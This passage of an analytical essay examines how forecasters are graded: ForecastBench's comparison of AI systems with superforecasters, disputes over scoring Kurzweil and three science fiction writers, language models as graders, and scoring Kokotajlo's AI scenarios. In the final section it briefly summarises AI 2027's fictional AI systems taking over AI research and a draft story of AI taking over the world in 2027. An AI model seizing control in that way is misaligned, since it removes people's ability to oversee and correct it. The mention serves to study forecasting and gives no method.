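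The superforecasters' record shows why the adjustment matters. On the 57 of their market questions that had been settled by August 2026, their raw Brier score was 0.0830 and the market price's was 0.1003, so they beat the market by 0.0173. These questions were harder than usual. The price had an average score of 0.0769 over all the settled questions, and comparing the superforecasters' raw score with that average would make them look worse than the market.

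The institute also tested its method in simulations, where the true ranking of forecasters is known. Dominus quotes each score's rank correlation with that ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation was 0.91 for the adjusted score, 0.81 for the Peer score, 0.78 for a version of the Brier skill score and 0.64 for the raw Brier score. The Peer score's drawback here is that forecasters get lower scores if they faced strong competition.

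Some of the simulations used questions that were much harder for the market than for the forecasters, or the reverse. These simulations are a useful test of what happens when the market price is a poor measure of difficulty, but they don't test what happens when forecasters pick questions that suit them.

### The dispute over parity

In autumn 2025 the superforecasters led GPT-4.5 with an adjusted score of 0.081 against 0.101 (lower is better). Early in 2026, Kučinskas and colleagues extended the trend and projected that AI would catch up in May 2027, with an uncertainty range starting in April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* on 16 July 2026, about ten months before the central estimate.

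Cassi AI built the top AI system. The institute tested whether the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate and got a p-value of 0.41, too high to reject equality. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. These values don't prove equality, because a test on a small or noisy sample can miss a real difference. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. The institute considered this important because these questions often call for judgment about one-off events.

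It cautioned that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and that the statistical extrapolation from them "grows less reliable over time". It also noted that the rankings could shift as more questions were settled, and that the results were more consistent with parity than with a clear AI lead.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the answer, replied eight days later in *Not So Fast* that the institute was comparing constantly improving machines with a single snapshot of people who had worked largely alone. The company also argued that many of the questions were unlike those that decision-makers ask. One "market" question was whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, which anyone can look up in a sports database. An earlier post, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, put the average at about eight superforecasters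 per question, while even Good Judgment's most basic client work uses at least 16.

These are fair limits on what "parity" means. Superforecasters who worked in teams would probably have done better, so the AI systems have matched the median of people working mostly alone, not the best that humans can do. But the age of the forecasts is less of a problem than Good Judgment suggests, because a score from 2024 can still be compared with newer ones if the adjustment between them is sound. For market questions, that depends on whether prices were as hard to beat in 2024 as in 2026. If traders have since become more accurate, perhaps by using AI themselves, the adjustment makes today's AI systems look worse than they are, and if the newer questions come from less accurate markets, it makes them look better.

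Good Judgment also complained about copying. Participants see a recent market price with each question, and Bastani and colleagues had found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Paleka and colleagues warn that claiming an AI system matches human forecasters can be circular if the system can copy human forecasts.

Copying the price can't explain the scores at the top of the leaderboard, though. Dominus calculated that a forecaster who submitted the price it was shown would score 70.9 on the Brier Index, where higher is better. That price is ten days older than the one used for scoring, and copying the newer one would score 72.3. The superforecasters, who also saw the older price, scored 75.6, and Cassi scored 76.6. Lower on the leaderboard, seeing the price makes a large difference. The institute's own test models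 typically scored 51.5 without it, barely better than answering 50% to every question, and 68.1 with it, which is still lower than if they had copied it exactly.

Dominus also tested 527 sets of forecasts against the market price. Of these, 442 were significantly worse, and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi, which beat the price by 0.0220, and the superforecasters, who beat it by 0.0173, came close. Each would be significantly better if it were the only one tested, and Dominus argues that it is fair to judge them by that standard because other people had singled them out before the analysis.

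That argument works for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as its human benchmark before it had any scores. It is weaker for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it already led the same leaderboard, and the leader of a large field has usually had some luck. In any case, the plausible range for Cassi's lead over the market (0.006 to 0.040) overlaps almost entirely with the superforecasters' (0.002 to 0.035). It is reasonable to describe the two as roughly equal, but these numbers don't show that AI is ahead.

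### A score that fell without any new forecasts

On 9 April 2026 the superforecasters' published index for market questions was 80.3. By 10 August it was 75.6, a fall of 4.7 points, although they hadn't made a single new forecast. Their lead over the market hadn't changed either. The fall came from the last step of the calculation, in which the institute adds back the average difficulty of all questions before it converts the result to the index:

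index = 100 × (1 − √(average difficulty + forecaster's score relative to the market)).

| | 9 April 2026 | 10 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average difficulty of market questions | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters' score relative to the market | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Superforecasters' index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Index for exactly matching the market | 76.3 | 72.3 |

As more questions were settled, the average question became harder, and the index fell for anyone whose lead over the market stayed the same. This can't have caused Cassi to overtake the superforecasters, because on any given day the institute adds the same average to everyone's score. But it makes comparisons between dates misleading. Someone who compared the superforecasters' 80.3 from April with Cassi's 76.6 from August would think the AI system was well behind, when in August it was slightly ahead.

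It also distorts statements about relative error. In April, Good Judgment converted the index back into Brier scores of 0.039 for the superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI system, and concluded that the AI's error was about 50% larger. The superforecasters were ahead of the market and the AI system was slightly behind it. With August's average difficulty, the same two scores relative to the market would convert to Brier scores of 0.060 and 0.079, making the AI's error about 33% larger. The score relative to the market avoids both problems, and Dominus recommends quoting it instead.

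### Evidence from shared questions

The simplest way to settle the dispute is to give humans and AI systems the same questions at the same time. The institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but had published no results from it by early December. In November, after conversations with people at the institute, Alexander (2026) still cited the July announcement in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* as the ForecastBench evidence that AI equals or beats top humans.

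Metaculus already runs such a comparison, and Good Judgment pointed out in its reply that professional forecasters had beaten AI systems there "by a large margin". That margin has since almost disappeared. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, down from 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The latest gap is not distinguishable from chance (p = 0.935), though individual professionals still took the top four places. In 2025, de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. By August 2026, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, he thought they were close.

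Everyone in the Metaculus comparison faced the same questions, so their scores can be compared without adjusting for difficulty. The comparison supports the institute's July claim, which makes it less likely that the extrapolation on ForecastBench was badly wrong.

### The assumption of constant advantage

The fixed-effects formula has one number for each forecaster and one for each question, but none for a forecaster being unusually good or bad at a particular question. It is therefore fair only if the variation in a forecaster's advantage from one question to the next averages out over the set they got. Using the market price to measure difficulty requires the same assumption.

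Dominus checked 423,396 forecasts on settled market questions and found that when the market's Brier score rises by 0.10, the average forecaster's rises by only about 0.067, not the full 0.10. Subtracting the market's whole score therefore overcorrects for question difficulty. It makes the average forecaster look 0.033 better on questions where the market scores 0.15 than on questions where it scores 0.05, a difference nearly twice the superforecasters' lead over the market.

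Some of this could be due to surprises. When something unlikely happens, the market's Brier score is high and anyone who was less sure does relatively well. But the pattern remained when Dominus sorted questions by their price, which doesn't depend on the outcome. The average forecaster did best relative to the market when the price was near 50% and worst when it was near 0% or 100%, a difference of 0.035. This makes sense because there is little room to improve on an extreme price. If the price is 2% and the event doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 0% beats the market by only 0.0004, but one who said 20% loses by about 0.04.

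The flaw hardly affects the humans' result. Strong forecasters' advantage varied less, by 0.013, and the superforecasters' mix of questions did not favor them. Correcting for that mix would raise their lead over the market from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

They were protected because they could not choose their questions. AI systems can't choose either, since the institute lists only those that answer at least 95% of the questions and enters a forecast of 50% for any they skip. The systems' question sets differ mainly because they took part at different times. Public forecasters choose their own questions, often for reasons connected to their advantage. They talk about subjects they know, and they are more likely to speak up when they think the consensus is wrong.

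Suppose a pundit beats the market by 0.04 on questions about computer chips and loses to it by 0.02 on everything else. In a tournament where a tenth of the questions were about chips, the pundit would trail the market by 0.014 overall. But if the pundit published only predictions about chips, the adjusted score would show a lead of 0.04, more than twice the superforecasters' lead.

Most pundits' predictions have no market price, but AI systems could supply a reference forecast instead. They can answer many questions cheaply, and the best now forecast about as well as top humans. A reader would have to ask them when the pundit makes the prediction, because systems trained later may have learned the outcome. Even a perfect reference forecast wouldn't show how well the pundit forecasts on other subjects. Measuring that would require the pundit to answer questions that somebody else picked.

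## Futurists graded decades later

Futurists mostly publish their predictions in books and essays that look decades ahead and give no probabilities. Usually nobody records what other people expected at the time, so there is no reference forecast either. Anyone grading these books and essays later has to decide which sentences were predictions, whether they came true and how surprising they would have seemed to the first readers. Graders have made these decisions so differently that the futurist Ray Kurzweil has received scores from 7% to 94%.

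### Kurzweil's marks, from himself and from others

Kurzweil, an inventor, believes that information technology improves along predictable exponential curves. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he used this idea to describe life in 2009, 2019 and later years. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. Counting the first two groups as correct gave him a score of 86%. In another self-assessment, which IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reproduces, he divided the book's forecasts into 108 predictions and gave himself a score of 94%.

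Kurzweil called a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a couple of years. He defended this category with his bet against Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. If a computer first passes in 2033, Kapor will win the money, but Kurzweil argues that his vision will still have been right, because Kapor thinks he is off by centuries. Tetlock's experts made the same "almost right" defence. It has some force against a sceptic who says "never", but much less for a ten-year forecast of something widely expected to happen eventually, because the date is most of the prediction.

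Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who has studied AI predictions, wanted grades from people other than Kurzweil. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) asked volunteers to mark 172 statements about 2009 from the same book on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false), with 3 for "cannot decide". Nine volunteers gave 42% of their marks to "true" or "weakly true" and 46% to "false" or "weakly false". In a second group, recruited through a site called Youtopia, the corresponding shares were 30% and 57%. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 volunteers, and about half of all marks were "false" rather than "weakly false".

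In 2022, Dan Luu, a software engineer and blogger, graded Kurzweil's predictions from a Wikipedia list that one of Kurzweil's business partners had cited to support the 86% figure. Luu found 59 predictions clear enough to grade and judged four of them correct.

| Grader | Predictions | Right or mostly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 108-item count | 108 for 2009 | 94% | 3% |
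| Kurzweil, 147-item count | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 105 for 2019 | about 24% | about 66% |
| Luu | 59, mostly for 2009 and 2019 | 7% | 93% |

Luu's figure is low partly because his list includes many predictions for 2019, on which Kurzweil did much worse. But Kurzweil's 86% and the volunteers' 42% cover the same year and book, so that gap comes from how people read the text and divided it into predictions. Other futurists have also graded themselves generously. The blog post *More on technological forecasting accuracy* calls Kurzweil's marks "essentially sound" and rates its author's own forecasts from the 1990s as 66% correct and 22% essentially correct. One exception is the programmer Steve Yegge, who thought people had been too generous about his predictions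 from 2004, which Luu gave about 50%.

### One prediction graded both ways

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 computers with high-resolution displays would range in size "from rings and pins and credit cards" up to a thin book. He marked this "essentially correct", pointing to e-book readers, a wrist computer and the iPod nano, a music player that people wore on their clothes and that was not much larger than a credit card. He gave no example of a computer the size of a ring. Luu graded Wikipedia's shorter version, which lists the four sizes, and marked it wrong because only the book-sized computers existed.

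A strict grader treats the sentence as one prediction and marks it a miss, because the small end of the range Kurzweil described is missing. A lenient grader can split it into four predictions and count two hits, for the book and the credit card, and two misses. Kurzweil treated it as one prediction and, in effect, counted it as a hit. The three methods give scores of 0%, 50% and 100% on the same evidence.

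The strict grade seems fairest here. Computers were already shrinking in 1999, so the ring and the pin were the bold part of the prediction, and that part failed. As a general policy, though, strict grading penalizes futurists for putting more detail in each sentence. Suppose each detail in a futurist's book has a 70% chance of being right, independently of the others, and every sentence contains four details. A grader who scores each detail separately will give the futurist about 70%, while one who requires whole sentences to be right will give about 24% (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). An equally accurate futurist who put one detail in each sentence would get about 70% from both graders.

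This accounts for much of the disagreement about Kurzweil. Before recruiting volunteers, Armstrong graded ten randomly chosen paragraphs from the book himself and found five at least partly true. One reader scored the same paragraphs four out of ten, and another scored them one or two, explaining that he had required every part of a prediction to be basically right.

Splitting a sentence into separately graded predictions can also inflate a score. Kurzweil predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true, but wondered why the second half earned a separate point.

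### Averaging the graders

More graders make a score less dependent on one person's temperament, but they may still disagree. In the 2019 exercise, the standard deviation of the marks for a statement averaged 0.97. It would have been 1.4 if the volunteers had spread their marks evenly over the five grades, so they agreed only moderately. They were unanimous on just five statements, all of them false and all about virtual reality or simulated company.

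In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong told volunteers to ignore how specific or trivial a prediction was, so "people will breathe oxygen" would count as true. The prediction with the best average mark was that the human underclass would continue to be an issue. Armstrong argued that this was less obvious in 1999, when many people expected technology to bring utopian changes, than it looks now. Even so, because the scoring ignored difficulty, the prediction earned as much credit as a correct one about virtual reality would have.

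Luu objected to the way people summarise these marks. About 12% of all marks were "true", but Luu argued that this figure is a poor guide to the share of predictions that were true. He instead averaged the marks for each prediction. Only three of the 105 predictions (about 3%) had an average that rounds to "true".

Luu's method is also biased, because averaging the grades for each prediction pulls results away from both ends of the scale. If 60% of graders call a prediction true and 40% call it weakly false, its average is 2.2, which rounds to "weakly true". Averaging also lowers the share of clear misses, from about half of the marks to 30% of the predictions (32 of 105). As Luu noted, volunteers could skip statements, which can distort a pooled total, but they filled in 86% of the possible marks, so the distortion is probably small. By either method, Kurzweil's clear misses for 2019 far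 outnumber his clear hits.

### Arb's study of three science fiction writers

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky has argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and he wanted to test the common objection that people have always been bad at predicting the distant future. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, he explains that he was looking for people who had thought about future technology but had not become famous for being right about it. He remembered that science fiction had a "Big Three", searched for the phrase and took the names that came up.

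Arb collected 475 files containing about a third of the writers' nonfiction (essays, books and interviews), and found predictions by searching for patterns of words and by reading. Most predictions had no date, so Arb generally gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated ones. It then marked each prediction as correct, incorrect, or "ambiguous or near miss", and dropped any unrelated to technology. It also offered readers $5 for every spreadsheet cell they convinced it to change.

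Arb rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 to 5. A 1 meant the prediction was already generally known when the author wrote it, a 2 that it was the consensus of experts, and a 3 that it was speculative but on trend. A 4 meant it was above trend or oddly detailed, and a 5 meant it was "prescient, no trend to go off". The table shows Karnofsky's figures for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. The percentages leave out ambiguous cases and near misses.

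| | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate, all | Hit rate, technology only | Hit rate, difficulty 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 73% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 51% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 41% | 6% |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use the screen of a phone to study documents and read books. But he also expected ground vehicles that travelled a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky called Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's "really bad".

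Readers who took up Arb's offer found that some grades depended on a single word or on the surrounding page. Around 1950 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner", which Arb marked wrong. One reader objected that Sputnik flew in 1957. Arb's data collector replied that the passage just before the prediction describes an elderly aunt retiring to the Moon, so Heinlein meant travel for ordinary people. The reader checked the book and accepted that the context favoured Arb. The same reader challenged Heinlein's prediction that a continent-wide electronic "brain" would control all aircraft, which Arb had marked right. Arb changed the grade to ambiguous, while the reader would have called the prediction a miss.

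### Judging difficulty when the answer is known

Karnofsky's reading depends on the predictions having been hard to make, but Arb's raters judged difficulty about half a century later, when they could easily know what had happened. Hindsight can distort such ratings in either direction. Predicting phones that show documents may now seem easy because such phones are familiar, while a rater impressed by a correct prediction may call it harder than it was. Arb's top grade may encourage the second mistake, because a prediction can hardly be called prescient unless it comes true.

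The results give some reason to doubt the difficulty ratings. Hard predictions should fail more often than easy ones, yet Clarke was right on 58% of the predictions that Arb rated 4 or 5 and on 45% of the rest. Asimov was right on 48% of the hard ones and 42% of the others. Chance could explain both gaps, since only 24 of Clarke's hard predictions and 21 of Asimov's had a clear outcome. Heinlein shows the opposite pattern, having been right on 6% of his hard predictions and 42% of the others, but hindsight may have contributed to that too, because a predicted colony looks further from the trend of its time if nobody built it.

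Raters also disagree about how difficult a prediction was, even when they agree on its outcome. In 1964 Clarke predicted that communications satellites would let people contact their friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where they were. Arb first rated the difficulty of this prediction as at least 4, then lowered it to 3. Karnofsky thought it was more impressive than any of Clarke's dated technology predictions that Arb still rated 4.

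The best remedy is a record of what people thought before the outcomes were known. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* remembered reading Kurzweil's book in high school and writing in the margins whether each prediction seemed right. Notes like these from a few dozen readers would serve as a reference forecast. They would still understate Kurzweil's contribution a little, since agreeing with an idea is easier than coming up with it.

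### Why Karnofsky and Luu disagree

Karnofsky concluded that the record of past futurists was "fine". He argued that their predictions were casual, and that today's more careful forecasts about AI deserve serious attention if they are at least as good as Asimov's. Luu thought the record was terrible and accused Karnofsky of rounding up at every step, as Kurzweil had.

Luu and Karnofsky looked at different people. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found only three with enough concrete, checkable predictions for a meaningful accuracy rate: Kurzweil (7%), the physicist Michio Kaku (3%) and the business writer Patrick Dixon (10%). Others, such as Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*, were too vague. Futurists may become famous by making bold claims. Similarly, Tetlock found that more prominent experts tended to be more overconfident. Karnofsky's method avoids that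 problem, but three writers are a small sample, and stories may not stay famous if their imagined future soon looks silly.

Luu also rejected many of the statements Arb had counted. In one passage marked as right, Asimov asked a series of questions about what computers might do to professional sport, such as whether the public would lose interest. In another, he wrote that computers "may well" foster human creativity. Luu would have graded neither, because no outcome could have proved them false. The Hamilton students had a middle category for hedges like "may well", which at least kept them from counting as hits.

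Karnofsky's percentages exclude near misses, while Luu counts them as wrong. Arb put near misses in the same category as ambiguous cases, so Luu's rule can't be applied exactly, but counting the whole category as wrong gives a lower limit for each writer's accuracy. Asimov falls from 44% to 35%, Clarke from 47% to 40% and Heinlein from 32% to 28%. Even Heinlein's figure is nearly three times Dixon's, so near misses can't be the main reason for the disagreement. Which people were chosen and what counted as a prediction probably matter more. Luu criticised examples from Arb's list without regrading all of it, so nobody can say how much each contributes.

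Karnofsky admits that he has no benchmark separating "fine" from "bad", and Luu's figures have the same problem. The only perfect score in Luu's survey is Bryan Caplan's 23 wins from 23 public bets, and Luu explains that Caplan mostly takes the safe side when others make unrealistic claims. Some of Kurzweil's defenders say that getting 7% of predictions right is respectable for someone so bold. Luu replies that the correct predictions were mostly dull ones, such as that the world economy would not collapse. This is a good answer because forecasters earn credit for boldness only when their bold predictions come true.

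Luu is therefore more convincing about Kurzweil, and Karnofsky has a point about Asimov, whose hits include several that were specific and far ahead of their time. But a hit rate of 44% shows foresight only if informed people in 1964 would have given those predictions a much lower chance, and the only evidence that they would have is a set of difficulty ratings made in 2022.

### A hundred predictions from 1967

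Graders do not have to search for predictions if the author has already listed them. In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016) describes how Richard Albright had eight experts grade the list in a 2002 paper. They judged about 45% of the predictions accurate. Cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business were among the best predictions, and human hibernation was among the worst.

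The list fixes which predictions to count, but graders still have to interpret them. The experts disagreed most about loosely worded items, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". Their scale also combined whether a prediction had come true with how much the expert admired it. Predictions that had come true got a 1 if they were truly remarkable and a 2 if they were good, while a 3 meant the prediction might still come true. The two lowest grades were for predictions that were "just wrong" and for those that made the expert wonder what the authors had been thinking.

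Albright counted a prediction as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower. Suppose seven experts give a prediction a 2 because they think it came true but was fairly ordinary, and an eighth gives it a 3 because they think it has not happened yet. The average is 2.125, so the prediction counts as inaccurate. If one of the seven had found it remarkable, it would have counted as accurate. The 45% therefore depends partly on how impressed the experts were and may understate how many of the innovations had arrived.

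Kahn and Wiener also indicated their confidence more clearly than most futurists. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser rejected a milder reading, that they thought most of the items had a good chance, because they gave a second list of 25 "less likely" possibilities odds of even money "give or take a factor of five". Those odds correspond to probabilities from 17% to 83%, so the hundred items on the first list must have been above 83%.

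With 45 of the 100 coming true, a forecast of 90% for every item has a Brier score of 0.45, one of 83% has 0.39, and the milder reading of 65% has 0.29. All three are worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% to everything. On any of these readings, the forecasters were overconfident. Karnofsky accepts this but argues that overconfidence is a separate fault from having nothing useful to say. He is right, but Muehlhauser had no poll of experts from 1967, so he could not tell how surprising the 45 successes were.

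### Language models as graders

Arb's study took about eight person-weeks, which is too long to repeat for every commentator. In *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer of Sage, which ran the survey Cotra answered, tested whether a language model could do part of the job. He gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, a newspaper article by Asimov and asked them to extract its predictions about technology and score them with Arb's three grades. The test did not include collecting the texts, which had taken Arb five of the eight weeks.

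The number of predictions found in the same article varied between runs, from 6 to 17 for GPT-4o, even on settings meant to make its output repeatable, and from 12 to 17 for o1. In a run that Spicer considered typical, the model listed 15 predictions, which covered 10 of Arb's 14 because some matched the same item on Arb's list. It missed two about birth rates, perhaps because it did not classify them as technology, and two about space, which it had probably merged with others. Kurzweil's human graders had the same trouble with splitting and merging predictions.

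The model gave 7 of the 10 matched predictions the same grade as Arb, so it found and identically graded only half of Arb's 14. With so few predictions, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, and Spicer had already adjusted his instructions several times to bring the grades closer to Arb's. The model was generally harsher than Arb. Human graders of Kurzweil differed from each other on the same text by more than the model differed from Arb, so some of the model's "errors" may be defensible readings.

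Newer, much more capable models would probably extract predictions more consistently. They are also fast enough to apply several grading rules to the same text, which would show how much a futurist's score depends on the strictness of the grading. They could also run a check that one of Armstrong's readers proposed for human graders, in which half the graders judge a prediction and the other half judge its opposite. If the percentages of "true" verdicts on the two versions add up to more than 100%, the graders are too generous.

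Spicer did not try to automate the difficulty ratings, which he expected to be harder to automate. Text from the 2020s describes smartphones and Mars probes, and telling a model trained on it to imagine that it is 1964 doesn't remove that information. The training data may also include Arb's published grades. A safer method is to give the model forecasts, polls and trade journals from the period and ask it to find what experts then expected, with quotations that a person can check. Another is to train a model only on text from before the prediction and ask it for a probability. Either could supply the reference forecast that these studies lack, though old texts overrepresent the views of people who published, and a model trained on them would have the same bias.

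## Grading Daniel Kokotajlo's scenarios of AI progress

Daniel Kokotajlo's predictions are easier to grade than those of most futurists, which graders usually have to find in old books and wait decades to check. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo, a researcher who later worked at OpenAI, published *What 2026 Looks Like*. The essay tells a story of AI from 2022 to 2026, year by year. In April 2025 he and four co-authors published a longer scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over programming and then AI research, and become far more capable than people during 2027. Many of the dates in both stories have now passed.

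### Why a story is hard to score

A scenario combines many claims, so it will almost always be wrong if graded as a single prediction. Even if each of 35 independent claims has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.04%. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working out the details gives people specific hypotheses to argue about.

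The claims also depend on each other. Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that assumed the first had happened, and so on. In his history of 2026, companies build AI assistants with technology they developed in 2025 for the board game Diplomacy. Companies did build AI assistants, but they developed them differently. The Hamilton students discarded "if X, then Y" predictions when X did not happen. A grader who applied their rule would have to discard the prediction of AI assistants, which is one of Kokotajlo's best.

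Neither text gives probabilities for its events, and it is not obvious what kind of forecast each one is. Kokotajlo first called the 2021 essay *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*. In November 2025, the authors added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their modal (most likely) year for artificial general intelligence, and that their medians were somewhat later.

A scenario written step by step can predict progress too early even if its writer judged every step well. Suppose a technology needs five steps, and each has a 60% chance of arriving on time and a 40% chance of arriving a year late. A writer who always picks the likelier outcome will predict no delays. That is the most likely single path, but it has only an 8% chance (0.6⁵), and the median total delay is two years.

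### The 2021 essay, item by item

In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), Clara Collier of the magazine *Asterisk* went through the essay with its author. The table draws mainly on that article and on the essay itself. It lists the items that graders have discussed most, so its share of hits is not the essay's overall hit rate.

| Year in the essay | Prediction | What happened | Grade |
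|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | "The hype is building" | No agreed measure of hype | Too loose |
| 2023 | AI revenue repays training costs within about a year | OpenAI's revenue reached about $2 billion a year | Right |
| 2024 | The US and China fight over chips, with export controls | The US imposed controls in late 2022 | Right, but late |
| 2024 | The chip shortage eases as new factories open | The shortage got worse | Wrong |
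| 2024 | AI-driven propaganda shapes much of American politics online | Little sign of it on that scale | Probably wrong |
| 2025 | Developers make models run longer before answering, instead of making them bigger | They did, with "reasoning" models | Right |
| 2025 | AI matches experts at Diplomacy | An AI called Cicero played well in 2022 | Right, but late |
| 2026 | AI assistants do serious economic work | They do | Right |
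| 2026 | Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly | More than a billion do | Right, but too low |
| 2026 | Political camps live on separate internets, with their own email and payment systems | Some have their own social networks, but little else | Wrong |
| 2026 | Chatbots develop a shared story about their feelings and place in society | Chatbots do discuss this, in many different ways | Too loose |

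Some of these grades are debatable. Kokotajlo correctly described 2024 as a year with controls on chip exports, and Collier gives him credit for it. *Introducing AI 2027*, on the blog of Kokotajlo's co-author Scott Alexander, takes 2024 as the year the controls started and lists the prediction as an error. The 2024 chapter also mentions "Harris' election" in passing, which would be a clear miss if anyone counted it, since Kamala Harris lost.

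Kokotajlo told Collier that he had basically missed on propaganda. He said the effect might be as big as he had predicted without anyone realising, because the people who run bot farms don't publish their results. That is possible, but the same argument would excuse almost any prediction about hidden influence. He agreed that he was probably just wrong.

Kokotajlo was good at predicting what AI systems would be able to do and how companies would build them, but much worse at predicting what would happen with factories and politics. Collier suggested that people who expect fast AI progress underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo replied that chip factories were only one example, and that he had been too cautious about how quickly people would adopt AI. Both points are fair, but his record is still better evidence of how well he judges AI than of how well he judges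 society.

Jonny Spicer, who also tested language models as graders of Asimov's predictions, graded the essay more systematically in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025). He found 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024, of which, by his yearly counts, 19 were right, 9 were ambiguous or partly right and 7 were wrong. The share that was right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024, as one would expect when each year's predictions build on guesses about the year before.

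Spicer used Arb's three grades, worth 2, 1 and 0 points. He reported an average of 1.43 for Kokotajlo, although his counts give 1.34. Asimov's average was 0.82, but Spicer called the comparison somewhat unfair because Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average. Spicer spent about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition. He also changed several marks after showing them to Lifland, who was about to publish *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, so the grading was not fully independent.

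Another grader could easily have reached a different total. Kokotajlo wrote that in 2024 "we don't see anything substantially bigger" than the models of 2023. Spicer listed this among Kokotajlo's most impressive predictions, while Collier listed it among the things that didn't happen.

The essay also ends just before the boldest part of Kokotajlo's story, so a reader who judges him by the published years sees only the safer part. In a later comment on the essay, he explained that his draft for 2027 had AI taking over the world that year, but he found the takeover difficult to write about and never finished it. He may have given a takeover in 2027 less than even odds, since his median date for advanced AI was then about 2029.

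### Measuring the pace of progress

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, grades *AI 2027* by asking how fast reality is moving compared with the story. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, give each measurable prediction a multiplier. A result of 100% means that reality is keeping up with the scenario, and 50% means that it is moving half as fast. When reality has reached a level that the scenario also reached, the calculation amounts to

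pace = time the scenario took / time reality took.

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in early April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company is worth $500 billion by June, but OpenAI didn't reach that figure until October. Counting in whole months, this rise took two months in the scenario and six in reality, so the actual pace was 33% of the scenario's. With exact dates, the pace is between about 32% and 48%, depending on the day chosen in June. The project's own figure was 44%.

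When a quantity falls short of its predicted level, the forecast can be graded by the share of the predicted change that occurred. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, which is 2.5 of the predicted 13 points, or 19%. OpenAI's revenue, by contrast, was running at about $20 billion a year, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.

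The method also converts delays into a pace, which is more informative. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, found that everything predicted for August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September, and concluded that reality was only about a month behind. The scenario was then six months old, so reality had covered five months of the story in six, a pace of 83%. At that rate, the delay would grow to about four months by the start of 2027.

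The pace method gives partial credit to a prediction that comes true slightly late, which a count of hits would mark as a complete failure. But almost any outcome in the predicted direction produces some pace, so readers can't tell from the number whether the story itself is wrong. Kokotajlo's instructions include a separate check on whether events are roughly on track or heading somewhere else entirely, which the authors judge themselves.

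In February they found most of the descriptive predictions on track. They admitted that one, about how companies train models to follow a written specification, was already true when they published it. They also noted that the race was closer than they had expected, with the top American companies at most two months apart instead of three to nine.

### How the average moves the result

Lifland and Kokotajlo's headline figure in February 2026 was about 65%. They averaged the predictions within each category, such as computing power, and then combined the categories, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the method. With every prediction weighted equally, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%.

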